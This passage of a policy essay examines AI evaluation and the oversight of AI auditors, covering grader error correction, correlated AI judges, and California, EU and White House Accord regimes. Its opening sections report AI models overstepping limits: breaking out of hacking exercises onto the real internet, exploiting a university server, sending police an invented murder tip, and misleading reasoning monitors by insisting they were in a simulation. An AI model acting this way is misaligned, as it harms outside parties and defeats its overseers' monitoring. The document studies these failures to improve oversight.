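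Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and in which some signs suggested a simulation and others suggested reality. Such behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a small trial. The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 that Anthropic searched, so a trial of 100 runs would almost certainly have missed it.

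Anthropic later built an exercise like the ones that went wrong. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time. In a replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

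### Suspending the tests

A test may give accurate results and still have to stop because it harms people who never agreed to take part. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions for outside testers to resume:

1. The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
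2. Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
3. The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution.
4. The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
5. A monitor watches the model throughout, and alerts a human and ends the run if the model goes beyond those limits.

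These conditions resemble the written criteria an accreditation body applies before lifting a suspension. They address the known faults well. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a model that rarely tries to break out may not try during a rehearsal.

The restrictions widened in October, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had also misused real websites outside hacking exercises. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview used a security flaw to run commands on a university's server. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

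Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards, accesses websites*. It also dropped some public tests or moved them offline. In a trial, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better trial would use new cases invented by someone outside the engineering team. Anthropic should also say in advance what share of the new cases the tools must stop. Otherwise, outsiders will be unable to judge its decision to restore access, much as they could not judge the FAA's decision about Boeing.

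The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. A model may recognise a test more easily when it uses an imitation website instead of a real one, and some of the October incidents were discovered only because the models were using live websites. Testers who need live access could restrict it to sites whose owners have agreed, and use monitors that can block an action before it happens.

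### Programs and models as graders

People cannot read millions of AI outputs, so developers use automated graders, which are programs or AI models that score the outputs. Some graders apply fixed rules, such as the hidden tests in SWE-bench. These are consistent, but they may reject correct answers that nobody foresaw. An AI judge reads the output and decides whether it is good enough. It can accept unexpected answers, but the output may mislead it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation and concluded that nobody was at risk.

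Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied how people check AI judges in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool called EvalGen, which works roughly as follows:

1. The user writes criteria for a good output or accepts suggestions from an AI model.
2. The model writes several possible graders for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for an AI judge.
3. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
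4. EvalGen keeps the graders that agree best with the user's marks.

Nine practitioners tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but seeing the outputs changed their criteria, a pattern the researchers called criteria drift. For example, somebody checking summaries might start by failing any that omit a date, then realise after 20 summaries that most of the dates don't matter. Their first marks would no longer reflect what they want, so a grader that matched those marks perfectly would be wrong. The study was too small to measure how common the problem is. A simple precaution is to mark the first outputs again at the end and see how many verdicts change.

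In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents examined suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each. Together they judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The largest gap was in tests that were too lenient, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent. At Anthropic, however, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training tasks in use.

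### Correcting a grader's errors

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can correct its results. Two measures are needed:

- Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the grader flags, or 1 minus its miss rate.
- Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes, or 1 minus its false alarm rate.

The grader's flags include bad outputs that it caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

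observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags 8 per cent of a model's answers as harmful. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are harmful and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 harmless answers, so most of its 80 flags are mistakes.

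The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate if the grader flags 8% |
|---|---|
| 97% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 3.5% |
| 93% | 1.2% |
| 90% | −2.5% |

The last result is impossible. A grader with 90 per cent specificity should flag about 10 per cent of answers even if all are harmless. If it flags only 8 per cent of 10,000 answers, the assumed specificity must be wrong, at least for these answers. In a sample of 100 answers, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

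Developers can estimate the grader's specificity by having people check how it treats harmless answers. If it passes 190 out of 200, the true specificity could be between about 92 and 98 per cent, and the corrected rate between zero and about 7 per cent. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless answers.

Developers also have to repeat this check when the model changes. If a new model's writing style causes the grader to flag more harmless answers, specificity might fall from 95 to 90 per cent. The grader would then flag almost 13 per cent of all answers instead of 8, even though the share of harmful answers had not changed.

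### Graders that share a model

Using several AI judges helps less than it seems, because similar models make similar mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. This is close to what researchers have found in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. They also cite evidence that GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured its own writing.

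The problem is worse when the judge and the model under test come from the same family. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Aspect | Low independence | High independence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The auditee reviews itself | Somebody other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
| Shared technology | Auditor and auditee use the same underlying model | A human or a conventional program repeats the check |
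| Evidence | The AI system describes its own actions | Secure hardware produces records that the auditee cannot fake |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An AI auditor that a regulator appoints and pays still gets a 0 overall if it runs on the same model as the system it audits. This is harsh but sensible, since strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Readers still need all three grades to know what to fix.

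Adding more graders from one model family cannot remove the errors they share. Suppose that every grader in the family misses the same 10 per cent of faults, and that each also misses a random 20 per cent of the rest. One grader misses 28 per cent of faults, two together miss 13.6 per cent, and five miss just over 10 per cent. Adding more cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. Two graders from unrelated families that each missed 28 per cent would together miss only 7.8 per cent if their errors were independent.

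Different evaluators' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Using a different model or a human reviewer reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. They derived this figure from assumptions rather than measuring it. Two of these are that an AI auditor from the same family shares 90 per cent of its misses with the agent, and that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds.

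Genuine evidence may be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state what it covers and leaves out. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed the runs that contained the fourth incident.

### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding about an advanced AI system should state the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse automatically when an important one fails. A finding based on a benchmark might have these conditions:

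| Condition | What would end it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The best models score below 90% | A model scores higher | Keep old scores but use a harder test to compare the best models |
| At most 2% of questions are faulty | A review finds more | Correct the questions and rescore the models |
| The models have not seen the questions | A model recites one | Test again with new questions |
| Recognising the test does not change behaviour | An experiment shows a difference | Stop using the score to predict real behaviour |
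| The test environment is sealed | A scan finds an open connection | Stop testing and search earlier runs |
| The grader's specificity is at least 95% | A check by hand finds less | Correct the results or grade them again |

Brundage and colleagues suggest continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's settings. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a review. Auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals.

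A yearly audit alone would be too slow. If a finding depends on five conditions, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any week, the chance that all five still hold after three months is 27 per cent. Letting findings lapse automatically also makes it easier to admit that one is out of date, because nobody has to accuse the auditor or the company of anything.

But somebody has to notice that a condition has failed. The company will often know first, for example because it has changed the model, but it may prefer to keep the favourable finding. The audit contract should therefore require the company to report such changes and let the auditor check for them. If the conditions are so strict that findings lapse every week, people will start to ignore the lapses. A small change, such as a new feature, could instead narrow the finding to cover everything except that feature.

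Conditions can cover only the failures that someone has thought of. Before the break-ins, the conditions on a finding about Claude's safety would probably not have mentioned hacking exercises with an open internet connection and no permitted solution. Findings therefore also need to expire on a fixed date, even if every listed condition still holds.

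## Who can remove an AI auditor today?

If an American AI auditor forged its results, its clients could stop hiring it and prosecutors might charge it with fraud. But as of December 2026 no US state or federal agency has a working system for approving AI auditors, so none has an approval to withdraw. California is building one. In September 2026 it passed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a higher tier called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The main regimes compare as follows:

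| Regime | Who approves the auditor | Who inspects its work | What ends approval | Past audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California registry | State agency, on paperwork | Nobody routinely, but the agency may investigate complaints | A violation of the law | No rule |
| California IVOs | State agency | Nobody, unless the agency's procedures provide for it | Procedures must consider six grounds | No rule |
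| White House Accord | Each AI company | Nobody | No rule | No rule |
| EU notified bodies | National authority | National authority | Falling short of the requirements or neglecting duties | Authority reviews certificates, and sound ones can stay valid for a time |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Accreditation body | Accreditation body | Uncorrected faults or fraud | Depends on the accreditation body |

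### California's registry

From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its operating procedure. It must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but the law does not require the state to test the claim. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must print their registration number on all their advertising, but the law does not require them to include the notice there. Some American accounting firms advertised their PCAOB registration as a "seal of approval", and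 AI auditors could mislead customers in the same way.

Removal works like this:

1. Somebody reports misconduct through the website of the Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry.
2. The agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs.
3. If it finds a violation, it gives the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the fault or contest removal.
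4. It can then remove the auditor and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

Licensed accountants take a different route. The agency passes their cases to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

The law's main weakness is that it relies on complaints. The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An auditee that got an undeserved pass won't complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation. New York City's agency also waited for complaints about hiring software and received very few.

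Two other provisions would help an investigator. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years, so an investigator could re-examine old audits. They must also list in each report any material gaps in their access to the company's systems.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for an auditee within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee during the audit, so they can start one the day after it ends.

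### Six grounds for ending an IVO's designation

An IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that consider:

1. failures to follow appropriate standards
2. material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
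3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence
4. inadequate documentation
5. conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question
6. lapses in cybersecurity

The last ground matters because an auditor with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target for thieves. Together, the six grounds would cover the forgeries at BF Borgers and Andersen's dependence on Enron, but none mentions how often an auditor is wrong. The agency could treat a high miss rate as evidence of incompetence under the fifth ground, but only if someone had measured it. The law does not require anyone to inspect or repeat an IVO's audits.

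Each IVO reports on itself once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes any changes to its application details and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO could therefore complete the report honestly without disclosing any mistaken audits. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

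The rule on payment has a similar gap. An IVO can accept a market rate from the company it assesses, but no payment may depend on the result. This bans a bonus for passing a company, though the company can still hire somebody else next year, as auditors in Gujarat had to fear.

In earlier drafts of SB 813, the IVO's predecessor, a "multistakeholder regulatory organisation", was designated for a renewable three-year term, so the state would have had to review each organisation again. The final law sets no expiry date. The drafts also gave AI companies more legal protection. In one version, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and in a later one, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Companies therefore gain less from finding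 a lenient auditor, but they also have less reason to hire any auditor, and neither California law requires them to.

Neither law covers what happens to past audits when an auditor loses its approval. The agency's procedures could require a suspended IVO to tell its clients within 10 days, as a notified body must in Europe, and require another auditor to re-check a sample of the IVO's work.

### When California's rules take effect

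Governor Gavin Newsom brought most of the deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for IVOs and procedures for removing them | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

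The order's date for the registry is December 2027, though a law-firm summary on Mondaq gives both May and December of that year. For 13 months after December 2027, an auditor that loses its registration could legally keep auditing without one.

The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026, including on whether large AI developers should have to host IVOs in their offices. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning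 auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

Assigning auditors, the first change in the Gujarat experiment, deals with that pressure more directly than anything in SB 813. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the licensed IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could then compare what an auditor found with what later went wrong. Hosting auditors on site is riskier. They would see more but might not report it, just as Boeing's delegates knew about the danger in the 737 MAX and did not tell the regulator. State assignment and regular rotation would reduce that risk.

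None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026 and would have to pass it.

### The White House Accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

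Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as self-regulation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The Accord also has no rule on who qualifies as an auditor or who could remove one.

On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

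Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. It could then write standards that suit that auditor's methods.

In practice, only the company that hired an auditor under the Accord can dismiss it. The company might do so because the auditor is incompetent or too strict, and outsiders could not tell which. If one company discovered that its auditor was inventing results, the other five might never hear of it. By contrast, an American public company that changes its auditor has to tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The six companies could promise to do the same, and give the board committee alone the power to hire and dismiss auditors.

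Some of these auditors may come under California's rules in 2029. State law already requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an auditor who checks those controls under the Accord may also be doing a covered audit.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress

California regulates auditors but does not require audits. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed SB 315, the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of the most advanced AI models. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reposted Axios article, explains that a third party must report each year on whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. A developer could receive a good report for following a weak framework.

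A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by having outsiders test the models every four months, Ya Libnan reports. Anthropic supports the bill, but OpenAI has supported only a narrower version.

Draft legislation in Washington would let the federal government license IVOs and revoke their licences. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, includes third-party audits and would override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress overrode state laws in this way, courts might have to decide whether a law about auditors counts as a law about AI development. California could then have a registry of auditors without being sure that it could remove any of them.

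### Europe's power to overrule a national authority

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed procedure for removal. Article 36 closely follows the medical device rules. A national authority must investigate without delay if it has good reason to think a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. Unlike the article on medical devices, Article 36 guarantees the notified body a chance to answer the objections.

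The sanctions and the time limits for existing certificates are the same as for medical devices. But for certificates to stay valid after a withdrawal, a national authority must confirm that the AI systems pose no risk to health or safety, and also none to fundamental rights.

Under Article 37, the European Commission can investigate a notified body itself and ask the member state to act. If the member state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation. This is a valuable safeguard against lax national authorities, because certificates issued by one country's notified body are valid in all the others.

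These provisions have applied since August 2025, but there has been little auditing for them to cover. The rules for high-risk AI systems, which create most of the work for notified bodies, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even once the rules apply, many high-risk systems will not need a notified body, because their makers can assess them internally. General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-6 will not need one either. The Commission supervises their developers directly and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

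### Private certificates

A company can also hire a certifier to check it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like an ISO 9001 certificate, the resulting certificate covers the company's procedures, not its products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, including their auditors' competence. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS apply this standard and can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation by the usual steps.

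Another private standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It uses witnessed audits, which can expose an auditor who does not understand the system.

The owner of a private standard can stop accepting an auditor's work as quickly as Mozilla did. The auditor can still sell other kinds of AI audit, so the strength of the sanction depends on how much customers want that standard's certificate.

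### Too few auditors

Any plan for removing AI auditors has to account for how few there are. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers who could evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Outside auditors may therefore need help from the company they are auditing even to run their tests.

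Suppose ten teams outside the AI companies can evaluate the most advanced models, and each can do five audits a year. Six companies have two such models each. Evaluating every model every four months, as in the Massachusetts bill, takes 36 audits a year, and a yearly report on each company's safety framework takes another six. The total is 42 of the 50 audits the teams can do.

The remaining eight audits are almost enough to repeat one audit in five, as in Gujarat. But if an overseer removed a firm with two of the ten teams, the others could do only 40 of the 42 required audits and no repeats. The shortage would ease if other firms hired the removed firm's staff, so an overseer should consider barring only the people responsible and letting the rest work elsewhere.

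### An inspectorate that can revoke approval

Brundage and colleagues favour a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an AI auditor's approval. The threat of inspection would give every auditor a reason to be careful, including the many it never removes. The body could also act on evidence from several of an auditor's clients, whereas a single AI company sees only its own audit.

But if the new body hired two of the ten teams as inspectors, it would reduce the number of auditors as much as removing a firm would. It could hire fewer specialists by having people with a background in accounting or cybersecurity read the auditors' files, but they might not notice a badly designed test.

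Seeded faults would use the specialists more efficiently, because one flawed model can test every team. In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. An overseer that ran such tests could compare auditors directly and learn how much access they need. Four teams and one flaw are far too few to estimate a miss rate, so the overseer would need a growing collection of flawed models and would have to keep them secret.

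### Public evaluators for the worst dangers

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the most critical tests themselves. A public evaluator has no client to lose, can handle classified information about weapons, and can use legal powers to demand access. Its staff could also take over some of the work if the government removed a private auditor.

The United States is a long way from this. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the budget would pay for 40, with nothing left for computing.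 That is far short of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues have in mind.

More money would help with the staff shortage, since a public body could recruit from AI companies as well as from auditors. Limiting public tests to a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, would also keep the number of staff it needs realistic. But more money would not make the body accountable. A private auditor can lose its licence, whereas a weak public evaluator is hard to replace, and nobody can check results that it does not publish.

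### Competing private verifiers

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, favours private verifiers designated by the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, who argues that independent experts can adapt standards as the technology changes. Private verifiers can also pay market salaries, and steady demand for audits would encourage more people to train as auditors. The state would only have to judge the verifiers, which takes fewer specialists than judging every model.

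Verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient. The current shortage of verifiers offers some protection at first, because a strict verifier with a waiting list can replace a client that leaves. But the market has only six large clients, so a verifier that serves two of them loses half its income if one leaves. As more verifiers enter and the waiting lists disappear, the pressure to please clients will grow. The state should therefore start assigning verifiers to clients while there are still few verifiers.

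Fees could also keep small verifiers out. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors shared that cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a university group. Fees based on an auditor's income would avoid this.

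### Letting companies police themselves

The case for the Accord's approach is that AI companies already employ most of the experts and hold all the evidence. Anthropic's staff searched records that no outside auditor had and found the break-ins its models had committed during cybersecurity tests. Self-policing can also start within weeks, and it needs only six outside contracts, so it requires the least work from auditors, who are scarce.

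But a company that controls the evidence also decides how much of it the auditor sees. Under the Accord, the public is expected to trust auditors without any way to judge them. In that respect, the Accord is weaker than Gujarat's system before the experiment, where a regulator could at least disqualify an auditor.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter framework, which the Assembly committee describes. It would legally require developers of advanced AI to work with a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review noting where it disagrees. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information. Anyone could compare the published reviews with later incidents, which would make a bad evaluator easier to spot even if no agency could remove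 it. Publishing the reviews would take no extra specialist time, since the evaluator has to write up its findings anyway.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA, with the power to block the release of unsafe models. The FAA's record with Boeing suggests this would work only if the regulator's own staff examined enough of the evidence.

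### The objections from business

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 in the summer of 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the final version. The California Chamber of Commerce has objected over expertise and procedure. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had warned in response to an earlier version of the registry that AI auditing was still developing and audits were expensive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*.

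The worry about expertise is reasonable, because experts do not agree on what a good AI audit looks like, and an agency may mistake an unusual method for a bad one and remove a good auditor. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July would have created a seven-member commission with only one seat reserved for an AI safety researcher. The final law gives the commission's job to the Government Operations Agency and requires it to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will be advising on when to withdraw approval from the auditors who audit their employers.

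A shortage of auditors also makes a mistaken removal more harmful. In the earlier example, an overseer without the option of a review should remove an auditor who was more than 20 per cent likely to be bad. If the shortage made a wrongful removal as harmful as keeping a bad auditor, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. This is a good reason to begin with a quick review, or to suspend an auditor from only one kind of test. But it does not justify having no power of removal, because a bad auditor does more damage when clients have few others to choose from.

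On procedure, the objection is stronger against SB 813 than against AB 1405. AB 1405 entitles a registered auditor to notice and a chance to contest its removal, but SB 813 does not guarantee either to an IVO. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to write those protections into its procedures. It could also add a right of appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision, as the international standard for accreditation bodies requires.
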